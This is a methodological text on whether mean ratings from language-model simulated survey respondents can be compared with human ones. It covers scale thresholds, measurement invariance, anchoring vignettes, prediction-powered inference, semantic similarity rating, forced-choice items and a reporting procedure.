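This correction can give another result for the three-item example. Suppose item 3 is reverse-keyed, so that its gap of 1.1 after reverse-scoring was −1.1 in the raw ratings. A trait gap of 0.65 combined with a habit of answering 0.45 points lower on every item explains all three gaps exactly: 0.65 − 0.45 is 0.2 on the first two items, and −0.65 − 0.45 is −1.1 on the third. The researcher who freed item 3 found a trait gap of 0.2. Both analyses fit the data, but one attributes item 3's different gap to its keying and the other to its content. With several reverse-keyed items, the researcher could check whether they all show the same shift.

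Correcting ratings with a factor for a habit that shifts all answers in the same direction, such as agreeing regardless of content, assumes that the habit is equally strong on every item and that people's and models' intercepts are otherwise equal. The second assumption fails if models give a more flattering answer than people do to a particular item. The factor also can't remove a general tendency to give flattering answers or to avoid the end categories, because neither tendency shifts all answers in the same direction.

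Factor analysis normally detects a response habit because some respondents have more of it than others, but simulated respondents from a single language model may all have it to the same degree. The researcher then has to set the habit's effect on each item in advance and estimate its average level from the gaps between means, as in the three-item example.

Another approach uses a statistical model to divide respondents into unobserved classes that use the scale differently. Wallin and Huang warn that such classes may reflect response styles, different readings of the items, or a trait that isn't normally distributed. Deciding between these explanations requires information from outside the questionnaire.

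### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are a few fixed descriptions of other people that respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how respondents rate them show differences in how they use the scale. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 for comparisons between countries.

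For digital skills, vignette A might describe a man who can send emails but asks his daughter to install programs, and vignette B a woman who sets up her own computer and removes viruses from it. Suppose a person rates A as 2, B as 4 and herself as 3, while a language model rates A as 3, B as 5 and its persona as 4. The raw self-ratings differ by one point, but each falls between that rater's scores for A and B, so the corrected ratings are equal.

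With two vignettes, A and B, a self-rating can fall in five positions: below A, equal to A, between A and B, equal to B, or above B. The researcher compares these positions instead of the ratings. A more elaborate version uses the vignette ratings to estimate each group's thresholds and applies those thresholds to the self-ratings.

The anchoring vignette method has two assumptions. Response consistency means each respondent uses the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means all respondents understand a vignette as describing the same level of the trait. If both hold, the researcher doesn't need an unbiased questionnaire item.

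Response consistency could hold better for personas than for people in one respect, because a persona is itself a written description, so rating it is much like rating a vignette. But a model answering in the first person may give more flattering ratings than when it judges somebody else. Salecha and colleagues found that models described themselves more flatteringly when they were given more questions from which they could recognise a personality test. A vignette about a stranger might not prompt the same flattery, and the correction would then leave it in the trait gap.

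Vignette equivalence is also doubtful. In Song and Hong's study, removing malware was much harder relative to other tasks in the model's responses than in people's. The model's high rating of vignette B might therefore reflect a higher estimate of the woman's skill than people would give, which the correction would wrongly treat as a general tendency to give high ratings. Researchers can reduce this risk by describing several tasks in each vignette and by checking whether people and the model rank the vignettes in the same order, although the rankings can match even if the distances between vignettes differ.

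If a model gives both vignettes the same rating, no self-rating can fall between them. The vignettes have to differ enough for the model to distinguish them and be close enough to its personas to be informative.

No study appears to have used anchoring vignettes to compare language models with people. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* uses the term "anchors" for reference sentences that represent the points of a scale. Software converts a model's written answer into a rating by finding the reference sentence most similar to it. A vignette would instead show how the model itself uses the scale.

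### Calibration on human answers

Researchers who use simulated respondents in place of people can ask some real people the same questions and use their answers to correct the simulated ones. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from the more common practice of checking a model against people in one setting and then using it alone in another. They consider the more common practice useful for exploration but unable to rule out systematic bias.

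Even a small rate of labeling errors can bias a regression when the errors differ between the groups it compares. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, but regression estimates based on them were off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

#### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference. The researcher needs a sample of people with their answers and profiles, and a much larger set of profiles without answers. The language model predicts an answer for every profile in both. The estimate of the human average is

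human average − λ(model average for the sample − model average for the large set)

where λ is a weight, which here has nothing to do with loadings. Suppose 400 people average 3.0. For their profiles the model predicts an average of 3.4, and for the 10,000 profiles in the large set it predicts 3.5. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 3.0 − (3.4 − 3.5) = 3.1. According to the model, the 400 people have profiles that go with slightly lower answers than the population's, so the estimate is a little higher than their average.

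If the model's answers were all 0.7 points higher, the estimate would still be 3.1, because the 0.7 cancels in the subtraction. The adjustment only requires the model's answers to vary with people's answers, even if the model's intercepts and thresholds are wrong. If the answers don't vary together, the best weight is zero, and the estimate is the human average.

For the same reason, researchers can't use the method to compare people and models on the trait. In the example, the model's average rating is 0.4 points higher than that of the people with the same profiles. The method removes this whole gap, whether it arises because the model uses the scale differently or because it attributes too much of the trait to the personas. The cause doesn't matter to a survey researcher who wants the human average, but it does to one who asks whether a model is more anxious than people. When a model describes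 itself, no human answer is the correct one, and forcing its average to match people's would remove the difference the researcher wanted to measure.

Other calibration methods have the same aim. Some researchers estimate the model's average error for each kind of profile and subtract it from the predictions. Others regress people's answers on the model's and use the result to convert new model answers. This can also correct for a compressed scale. Both methods need enough human answers to estimate the error well. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with that many human answers would be just as happy using them alone.

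#### When the assumptions fail

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the sample and the large set represent the same population, or that the researcher can weight them so that they do. If volunteers from an online panel differ from the population in ways their profiles don't record, the corrected estimate is wrong for the same reason as the panel's own average, and adding more simulated answers doesn't correct it.

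The adjustment also assumes that the language model was not trained on the human answers in the sample, which is hard to check for commercial models. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would predict the population's answers equally well. Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 345 people on questions from the General Social Survey but only 13 to 79 people on six other survey programmes, possibly because it had memorised published results.

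#### How much precision simulated answers add

The gain in precision depends on R², the share of the variance in people's answers that the predictions explain. With a very large set of profiles, n people provide about as much precision as n/(1 − R²) people would without the model. For example, an R² of .10 increases precision about as much as surveying 11% more people would.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested this on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, using census data as the large set of profiles. For averages, conventional machine learning helped as much as adding about 7–12% more respondents, and language models helped less. Hullman and colleagues report similar figures from earlier work. In one study, combining 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275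 human decisions.

Sometimes adjustment gains almost nothing. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* reports a median within-country correlation of at most .028 between simulated and real answers. Using the simulated answers would be equivalent to adding less than 0.1% more respondents. Five demographic variables, used without a language model, reached a correlation of .210, equivalent to adding about 4.6% more respondents.

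Because the gains differ between questions, researchers also have to decide which questions benefit most from human answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) develops a method for dividing a fixed number of human answers among questions before collecting any.

#### Pooling and borrowing a known error

Bang and colleagues combine human and model data more directly, by treating the model's prediction as the answers of a number of extra respondents. Each of the sixteen models was worth 6 to 23 people on older surveys, and 7 to 49 on polls conducted after its training. If 40% of 100 real people agree with a statement and a model worth 23 people predicts 50%, the pooled estimate is 41.9%.

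Unlike prediction-powered inference, pooling leaves part of the model's bias in the estimate. It reduces error on average over many questions but can increase the error on a particular one. The tenth of questions on which the best model did worst accounted for half of its total squared error. Adding more models hardly helped, because they made similar mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen models together were as informative as 25 people, compared with 23 for the best model alone.

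If a model makes similar errors on related questions, researchers can use the known human answer to one question to correct the model's prediction for another. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of people approve of one politician and 55% approve of another, and a survey finds 60% approval for the first. The model's first prediction was 10 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 10 points from the second and gets 45%.

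This correction assumes that the model makes the same error on both questions, much as an anchor item has to be unbiased. Bang and colleagues show that if the two errors are equally large on average and have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the number of human respondents the model's prediction is worth by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). That is a factor of 2.5 at a correlation of .8, but below .5 the correction makes the prediction worse.

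## Changing how the model is asked and how it answers

Statistical adjustments are applied to ratings that a model has already given. Researchers can also change the prompt or the form of the answer to try to get people and models to use the scale in the same way. Small changes often have little effect. Song and Hong's new prompts, for example, still left the lowest category almost empty. A more drastic option is to stop asking the model for a number.

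### From a written reply to a rating

In semantic similarity rating (SSR), the model answers in words and separate software turns the answer into a rating. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) introduced SSR for market research in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. The researcher gives the model a persona and a product description and asks how likely it is to buy the product. The model writes a short reply, such as "I'd probably buy it".

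An embedding model then converts the reply into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for five reference sentences, one for each category, which range from a purchase being very unlikely to very likely. The software calculates the cosine similarity γ between the reply and each reference sentence, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. It then subtracts the lowest of the five similarities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

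p(r) = (γᵣ − γₘᵢₙ) / Σ(γ − γₘᵢₙ)

Suppose the similarities to the sentences for 1 to 5 are .50, .54, .58, .62 and .60. Subtracting .50 leaves 0, .04, .08, .12 and .10. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 0, .12, .24, .35 and .29, and the average rating is 3.82. Without the subtraction, all five categories would be almost equally likely, because "very likely to buy" and "very unlikely to buy" are about the same subject and have similar embeddings.

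### Purchase intent in 57 surveys

Maier and colleagues, who work at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, tested SSR on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. Each survey had between 150 and 400 American participants, 9,300 in total, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as personas with the participants' demographic characteristics. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when it saw the same product image as people did:

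| How the rating was obtained | Average rating | Similarity to people's distribution | Share of attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ticked a box | 4.0 | | |
| Model gave a number | 2.96 | .26 | 82% |
| Model wrote a reply, then rated it | 3.67 | .72 | 85% |
| SSR | 3.77 | .88 | 90% |

The similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The last column shows how well the products' simulated averages tracked their real ones, as a percentage of how well the averages from one random half of the participants tracked those from the other half.

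GPT-4o nearly always gave a 3 when asked for a number. Its average purchase intent rating was about a point below people's, but most of that gap disappeared when the same model with the same personas answered in words. The original gap was therefore mainly due to the answer format rather than a difference in purchase intent.

The improvement in ranking the products is less certain. When GPT-4o saw only a text description, asking it for a number reached 90% of the attainable correlation, while SSR reached 83%. SSR still produced the more realistic average and distribution.

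Part of that realism comes from the method itself, because SSR spreads each reply over several categories. Even if 300 simulated consumers all wrote the reply in the example above, their ratings would be spread over categories 2 to 5. The model's own ratings of its replies are single numbers without this built-in spread, so comparing .88 with .72 doesn't isolate the benefit of using embeddings.

A model's average rating can also move closer to people's while its ratings become less informative. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic details from GPT-4o's text-only prompts, its SSR average rose from 3.63 to 3.92, closer to people's 4.0, and the similarity of the distributions rose from .84 to .91. But the share of attainable correlation it reached fell from 83% to 47%, meaning it was much worse at distinguishing products people liked from products they didn't.

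*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers to closed questions, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. SSR was not included, but in two of the methods the model wrote an open answer and then classified it. These two brought no consistent gain over making the model choose from the listed options. Asking the model to state a probability for every option came closest overall to the distribution of people's answers, so a realistic spread may not require embeddings. However, three of the four surveys were about vote choice, and only one used a rating scale.

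### The reference sentences become the thresholds

People in the 57 surveys decided for themselves how keen they had to be to tick 4 instead of 3. For the simulated consumers, the reference sentences determined that threshold. If the researcher words the sentence for 4 more mildly, lukewarm replies move from 3 towards 4. SSR therefore has the researcher set the thresholds instead of the model, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they match people's thresholds.

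Even a sentence that hardly resembles the reply affects its rating. If the researcher in the earlier example rewrites the sentence for category 1 so that its similarity to the reply falls from .50 to .40, the average rating of the same reply drops from 3.82 to 3.65. The formula also tends to keep average ratings away from the ends of the scale. If a reply is identical to the sentence for 5, and its similarities to the other four are .60, .65, .70 and .75, its average rating is only 4.29. Maier and colleagues describe two settings that would alter this behaviour, but left both at their defaults.

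They reduced the dependence on particular sentences by averaging over six sets, which they had adjusted by hand to suit the 57 surveys. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well these sets would work elsewhere. Such tuning informally calibrates the method on human answers, and if a researcher adjusts the sentences until the model's averages match the human ones, the match is no longer evidence about the model.

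Later users have treated the sentences as the scale itself. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which applies SSR to the verdicts of simulated lawmakers, describes five fixed sentences that "define the five positions of the rating scale". Its version of SSR also gives the least similar category zero probability.

The choice of embedding model also matters, because two texts can share a subject but express different attitudes. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compared people's written opinions with statements they had rated from 0 to 6. The similarity between their embeddings tracked the ratings better after the researchers tuned the embeddings to reflect preferences.

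A fairer comparison would put people's written answers through the same software. It would then compare both sets of answers with the same reference sentences, but people and models might still express the same enthusiasm differently. Maier and colleagues found that participants typically wrote comments as short as "It's good", while the models gave detailed reasons.

### What different reference sentences did to the ratings

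*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* shows how much wording can matter. In the usual procedure, one model writes an answer and then rates it. The author was concerned that this is circular and tested SSR as an independent alternative. The pilot used 17 replies written by a person, each with a rating the author considered correct.

With formal reference sentences, such as "I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor", SSR rated 9 of the 17 replies correctly. With more vivid ones, such as a sentence about being "frustrated and angry the entire time", it rated 14 correctly. The study reports this as an improvement of 29 percentage points, comparing each wording at its own best settings. With the settings held the same, SSR got only 7 right using the formal sentences, so the wording alone changed the ratings of at least seven replies.

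In a larger test with 69 replies, SSR's accuracy ranged from 90% for questions about satisfaction to 33% for questions about importance. Switching to another company's embedding model raised accuracy on questions about ease from 56% to 100% but left importance at 33%. SSR can thus introduce errors that differ from item to item, much like the item-specific thresholds it was meant to avoid.

The author then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 replies, each aimed at a particular target rating. On average, Claude rated these replies 0.23 points below the target, GPT-4o rated them 0.15 below, and SSR rated them 0.08 above. GPT-4o made much the same errors as Claude, so most of the bias did not come from a model rating its own text.

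The study also argues that ratings by language models are artificially precise, because their errors had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for SSR. But these errors are measured from the intended rating, so a smaller variance mostly means better ratings. Claude gave the intended rating 73% of the time and SSR 50%. SSR had a smaller average error, which matters more for comparing means, but that average hides differences between topics. Claude's ratings were 1.02 points lower than SSR's on ease and 0.56 points higher on importance. Because one person set all the correct ratings for the pilot and the larger test, and no respondents rated themselves, the study cannot show which method would agree better with the boxes people tick.

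### Naming the ends of the scale

A much simpler change is to tell the model what the numbers mean. In most prompts in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, the scale was only a range such as "0-10", whereas people in the European Social Survey see a card with labels. On 13 of the 42 questions, the numbers run in the opposite direction to the question. For example, one asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and 1 means strong agreement. Qwen ranked the 30 countries almost backwards on it, with a correlation of −.82 between simulated and real averages. Ten of the 11 questions with a reversed ranking were among those 13.

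The study then named both ends of the scale in words on 22 questions. The median correlation between Qwen's country averages and the real ones was .65, compared with .32 in a run with numbers only. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real individuals rose from .010 to .079. No other change in the study improved the prediction of individuals, but .079 is far below the .210 obtained from demographic variables alone. Naming the ends also largely corrected the reversed questions for a second model, Llama. Both models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

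Reading a scale backwards can distort a model's mean rating more than an ordinary difference in thresholds does. If people average 2.0 on a five-point item where 1 means "strongly agree", a model with the same attitude that takes 5 to mean "strongly agree" averages 4.0. Stating in the prompt what 1 and 5 mean can remove this error and brings the prompt closer to the question people answered.

The reported gains are in correlations, so the means may still not be comparable. With numbers only, Qwen's answers were too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.36 to 1.40 points, and ranking the countries better would not necessarily reduce that bias.

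### How much depends on the prompt

If naming two endpoints can reverse a ranking, other details of the prompt may matter too. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of such details with that of the persona. They used five personas and wrote five versions, meant to be equivalent, of each of four other parts of the prompt: the wording of the persona, the instructions, the wording of the item and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5 or A–E. Combining these gives 3,125 prompts per item.

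Thirteen open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters answered a Big Five questionnaire and one on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. On the Big Five, two equivalent prompts for the same persona gave answer distributions 0.50 to 1.05 scale points apart on average, depending on the model. This distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, so the means can differ by less. In most models, changing the instructions or the option symbols affected answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item.

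Schwager and colleagues summarise the problem as an artefact share:

artefact share = V(wording) / [V(wording) + V(persona)]

V(wording) is the variation explained by the four parts that should make no difference, and V(persona) is the variation explained by the persona. If the four parts explain 30% of all variation and the persona explains 20%, the artefact share is 60%. The artefact share exceeded 50% for many items, including some in the largest models. On the second questionnaire, the median share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

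The artefact share depends on how much the five personas differ, and more contrasting personas would lower it. A share of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a score comes from the prompt. The persona descriptions in this study were mainly about hobbies and daily life, and may have contained little information about a trait such as narcissism.

Schwager and colleagues also read the answers from the probabilities of the option symbols. Ahnert and colleagues found this method unusually sensitive to format. In the largest models they tested, agreement across four presentations of the options (where 1 is perfect) was .27 for one common version of the method and .74 when the model had to choose a listed option. Other ways of collecting answers might therefore give smaller artefact shares, and so might larger models.

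Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging over many equivalent prompts. This would make a model's mean less dependent on one wording, but it would not remove a bias that all the prompts share.

### Choosing between two statements

Forced choice avoids asking how well a single statement applies. The respondent sees two statements, such as "I make friends easily" and "I finish what I start", and decides which is more accurate. If both have the same loading λ, the choice depends on

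λ(η₁ − η₂)

where η₁ is extraversion and η₂ is conscientiousness. A habit of agreeing makes both statements more attractive and cancels out. So does a preference for flattering answers, provided the statements are equally flattering.

Okada and colleagues used this second property to reduce flattery. They built 30 pairs of statements, each pair matching two statements about different traits whose desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. As reported earlier, telling models to make a good impression then changed far fewer trait scores. The scores also correlated less strongly with the traits assigned to the personas, though most correlations stayed at .50 or above. This may be partly because the models gave fewer answers, making 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings.

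However, their questionnaire still has a rating scale. Models chose one of seven positions, ranging from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate, so each pair has six thresholds. A model that avoids end categories can still avoid them here. A plain choice between two statements removes the categories, but a model may still prefer whichever statement comes first or second, so researchers also need to swap the order.

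#### Why absolute levels are hard to recover

The subtraction that removes response habits also removes the overall level of the traits. Suppose a person is at 1 on extraversion and 0 on conscientiousness, while a model is at 3 and 2. The difference is 1 for both, so they prefer the same statement equally strongly. Simple scoring has the same limitation. If each of 30 choices earns one point for the trait of the chosen statement, every respondent gets 30 points in total, an average of 6 for each of the five traits. A model therefore can't score higher than people on all five, even if it is higher on every trait. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, and Okada and colleagues warn that they don't support valid comparisons between respondents.

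Okada and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that treats each choice as the difference between two unobserved preferences and estimates the traits behind them. Such a model can recover trait levels if the pairs contain enough information. For example, the choice between "I make friends easily" and "I leave things unfinished" depends on the sum of extraversion and conscientiousness, because the second statement is reverse-keyed. But the first statement is also much more flattering. So the pairs that are most informative about trait levels are often those in which a preference for flattering answers does not cancel out.

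Comparing models with people would also require each pair of statements to have equal loadings and thresholds in both groups, as with the items on a rating scale. Okada and colleagues did not give their questionnaire to people, but they recommend doing so and scoring both groups with the same statistical model. Without evidence that the pairs work the same way in both groups, even a difference in profile, such as a model being more extraverted relative to its conscientiousness than people are, could come from the statements.

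## Which comparisons of means can be reported, and with what caveats

No adjustment or prompt guarantees scalar invariance between people and a language model. Researchers can still report some comparisons of averages, because not every claim depends on it:

| Claim | Invented example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | The model's average rating is 0.5 points above people's | The same items, answer options and scoring |
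| Trait gap | The model is more anxious than people | Equal loadings and thresholds for people and the model, and a reason to rule out a shift common to all items |
| Ranking of models | Model A is more anxious than model B | The same conditions, but between the models |
| Change within one model | A stressful story makes the model more anxious | The same use of the scale before and after the story |
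| Comparison of changes | The story affects the model less than it affects people | Stable use of the scale in each group and equal loadings; for rating categories, also similar thresholds and starting levels |

The raw difference between human and model mean ratings can be reported whatever the response thresholds are, because it describes only the answers. Attributing it to a difference in the trait may be wrong, because different thresholds can also produce a difference in means.

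A different significance test does not solve this. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for ordinal regression because averages treat the categories as equally spaced. That is good advice for one population. In the earlier threshold example, however, both groups have the same trait distribution, yet even a rank-based test, which ignores spacing, ranks the model higher, because the simulated respondent picks the higher category in about 64% of random pairs (counting ties as half). An ordinal regression that gives both groups the same thresholds also wrongly shows a higher trait level for the model.

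When scalar invariance fails, researchers usually advise caution about comparing means. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, for example, compares samples of Turkish-speaking and English-speaking people. Equating the loadings lowered the CFI by at most .007, but equating the intercepts lowered it by .023 to .061. The researchers kept their analyses of how the traits are related and advised caution about the differences in means. They were right to treat the two separately, but a reader can't tell from "caution" whether a difference might shrink, disappear or reverse.

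### Ranking models

Researchers can rank models by their mean ratings only if the models all use the scale in the same way, though people don't have to use it that way too. This condition is hard to meet, because Meyer and colleagues found that response habits accounted for most of the variation between models. Suppose model A has a trait level of 3.2 and adds 0.8 to every answer, while model B has a trait level of 3.6 and no such habit. On forward-keyed items, A scores 4.0 and B scores 3.6, so A ranks higher even though B has more of the trait. Balancing the scale with reverse-keyed items would correct the order here.

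Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, did not assume that their models used the rating scale in the same way. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, the same model judged what the writer of the description thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers scored these labels from 0 to 1. Answers in Arabic and Chinese were more positive on average than those in other languages, and the German model Teuken tended to choose "very negative".

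Buyl and colleagues rejected subtracting each language's overall average from the ratings of individual people, because the scale has a maximum. Every model rated Nicholas Winton, who organised the rescue of Jewish children before the Second World War, "very positive", the maximum, in every language. If Chinese ratings average 0.1 higher than English ones, subtracting the difference leaves Winton at 1.0 in English and 0.9 in Chinese, even though the models rated him the same in both. They also could not tell whether the models rated people more generously in Chinese or whether their list favoured people who are admired in Chinese texts.

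They therefore looked at which people had the largest differences, or at averages over many people with the same political tag, which are less affected by the limits of the scale. Suppose one model averages 0.8 for environmentalists and 0.6 for nationalists, and another averages 0.7 and 0.5. Both rate environmentalists 0.2 higher, even though the first model's ratings are higher overall. This relative claim holds if a model's ratings are all shifted by the same amount, but not if the model avoids the end labels.

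### Changes within one model

An experimenter may want to know only whether a model's answers change between two conditions, such as before and after it reads a stressful story. In the linear model, with the same intercept and loading in both conditions, the change in the average answer is

(ν + λη_after) − (ν + λη_before) = λ(η_after − η_before)

The intercept cancels out of a change in the model's mean rating, so it doesn't matter whether it matches people's. With ordered categories, the size of the change depends on the thresholds, but if these stay fixed and the whole trait distribution moves up, the mean rating rises too.

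*Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) argues that assumptions about thresholds are especially plausible when comparing a group with itself at another time. They are less safe for a language model, because the text that introduces the new condition may also change how the model uses the scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, translating the persona and questionnaire from Lithuanian into English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between repeated runs. A sensible control is a neutral text of the same length and format. The experimenter can also include items that the text should not affect. If ratings on those rise too, the model's use of the scale has probably changed.

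### Comparing a model's change with people's

Survey researchers already distinguish the level of a mean from changes in it. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) notes that convenience samples often reproduce the treatment effects of representative samples despite differing from them in other respects. In the linear model, equal loadings are enough for a given change in the trait to shift both groups' mean ratings by the same amount, even if their intercepts are far apart. With a loading of 0.8, a trait rise of 0.5 adds 0.4 points to both the human mean and the language model's mean.

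Thresholds limit this argument. With the thresholds of the earlier example, a trait rise of 0.5 from a mean of 0 raises people's average rating by 0.48 points, from 3.00 to 3.48, but the model's by only 0.28, from 3.45 to 3.73. A researcher would report that the intervention worked about 40% less well on the model, even though it had the same effect on the trait. The model's trait level would have to rise by about 0.87 to match the human change in ratings.

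Even when the thresholds are equal, the change in a group's mean rating depends on where the group starts. If people start at a trait level of 1.5, close to the top of the scale, the same rise of 0.5 adds only 0.30 points to their mean rating. The researcher should compare the changes on the trait scale of an ordinal model, or at least choose a topic on which both groups start near the same level.

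Many researchers divide each change by the group's own standard deviation. In the threshold example, this nearly removes the distortion, giving effects of 0.47 for people and 0.42 for the model, because the thresholds compress the model's spread as well as its change. But if the model's ratings vary little because its personas are too alike, dividing by that small spread inflates the effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models often produce larger effect sizes than people, and this inflation may be one reason.

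The choice of unit can change the conclusion. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed one fact in each persona, such as whether the person was a manager, and asked the models again. Changing the role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. The same effect was 1.07 when divided by the spread of the models' own shifts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing the gender had an effect of 0.10 in human standard deviations but 0.40 when divided by the spread of shifts. Human standard deviations or plain scale points are better because they measure humans and models in the same unit.

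#### Matching levels is not evidence about changes

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that match people's answers also predict how a treatment changes those answers. They used three small models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages and exercises about climate change. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were 7% larger than those of ordinary regressions, but their errors in the treatment effects were 2.1 times as large. Showing the models answers from similar real people made the predicted answers more accurate but the treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

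Li and Ji's result shows that a close match in the control group is poor evidence about a treatment effect. We can't tell whether thresholds were responsible, because Li and Ji did not separate scale use from errors about the trait.

A high correlation between simulated and real effects also doesn't show that the effects are the same size. If every simulated effect were 60% of the real one, the correlation would be 1. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a correlation of .85 for GPT-4 across 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Hullman and colleagues describe proposals to use models only to find the best of several interventions, and warn that such a ranking is less fine-grained than it appears.

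### A reporting procedure

A researcher who wants to compare means between people and a model can take five steps:

1. Report the share of answers in each category, for every item and both groups, before reverse-scoring. An average of 3.0 can come from a group that always answers 3 or from one split between 1 and 5.
2. Test invariance with an ordinal model. If the model leaves categories empty or the estimates do not converge, say that invariance is untested. *Plausible but Not Valid* left its planned ΔCFI check out of the scoring for this reason.
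3. Estimate the trait gap under several sets of anchor items, each with a reason that doesn't depend on the result. The three-item example gave gaps of 0.2 and 1.1 under two such choices. If the sign changes, report no direction.
4. Repeat the study with several equivalent prompts and option orders chosen in advance, and report the range. Picking the best prompt afterwards is risky because, as *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found, a prompt that improves the match with individuals can worsen the match with the overall distribution.
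5. Name the model, its exact version, the access dates and the settings, and keep the raw answers. Providers withdraw models, sometimes in the middle of a study.

The fifth step is already close to standard practice. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents a 14-item checklist called *GUIDE-LLM*. More than two thirds of an expert panel voted for each item. Researchers who complete the checklist report the model version, settings, number of runs and exact prompts, whether they changed the prompts after seeing interim results, and how they turned words into numbers. None of the items covers category frequencies or an invariance test, so researchers can complete the whole checklist and still compare means that are not comparable.

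### When human answers or other models are missing

Researchers often have only the means and standard deviations from a published human study, which are not enough to test invariance or choose anchor items. They can ask for the original data or, failing that, survey a small human sample. If neither is possible, they can report the raw difference in means and calculate how large a difference in thresholds would produce it if the model and the humans did not differ on the trait.

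When a treatment effect has no human benchmark, Li and Ji recommend comparing the model's results with those of similar past experiments or running a small pilot. As a last resort, researchers can edit the message, for instance by reversing its argument, and check that the simulated answers change accordingly. A model that fails this check is unreliable, but passing it doesn't show that the simulated effect is the right size.

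If a study tests only one model, its claim should name that model and version. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that studies of simulated respondents usually report one version per model, yet newer versions are not always closer to people. In their first audit, Claude Opus 4.8 had an overall similarity score of 0.74, lower than its predecessor's 0.79. If the single model also answers as itself, an invariance test is impossible, and the study can report only raw gaps and changes between conditions.

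### The Eysenck questionnaire as a test case

Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 826 students with the same age and gender distribution as a published Spanish sample, then answered a short Eysenck personality questionnaire as each student. The questionnaire has four scales of six yes/no items, so each scale is scored from 0 to 6. Yes/no items have no middle options, so GPT-4o could not avoid the end categories, but each item still has one threshold, between "no" and "yes".

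| Scale | Spanish students | GPT-4o, Spanish | GPT-4o, lowest to highest in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.56 | 2.21 | 2.21 to 3.25 |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 | 3.28 | 2.17 to 3.28 |
| Psychoticism | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.39 to 2.11 |

The differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but the researchers had only summary statistics for people, did not test invariance, and left the factor structure to future work. The Spanish study examined invariance between men and women, so it provides no evidence about GPT-4o.

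They did not report how often each item received a "yes", but the standard deviations give some indication. For extraversion, the simulated sample had an average of 2.21 and a standard deviation of 2.67, close to the maximum of 2.89 possible with that average. Most simulated students must have scored close to 0 or close to 6, so the average describes few of them. Cronbach's alpha in the simulated sample was .97. The human average and standard deviation imply an alpha of at least .81, so the human items may well have been less closely related, and equal loadings are doubtful too.

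People's extraversion score of 4.56 means that they gave the extraverted answer 76% of the time, while GPT-4o gave it 37% of the time. By a rough calculation that assumes all six items behave alike, thresholds about one standard deviation higher for GPT-4o would produce this whole gap. For neuroticism, thresholds about a third of a standard deviation lower would be enough, so that gap is much easier to attribute to thresholds. Flattery is an unlikely cause of either gap, since it would normally make the simulated students more extraverted and less neurotic.

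Repeating the study in other languages leads to the same judgement. The simulated students scored lower than the Spanish students on extraversion in every language, but on neuroticism they scored higher when the study was run in Spanish and lower when it was run in Turkish. The averages also depend on the randomness setting, since GPT-4o without personas averaged 0.26 on extraversion with randomness switched off and 3.41 at a moderate setting. Ferreira and colleagues chose GPT-4o over two older models partly because its scores were closer to the Spanish averages, so any later agreement with those averages is weaker evidence that the model resembles the students.

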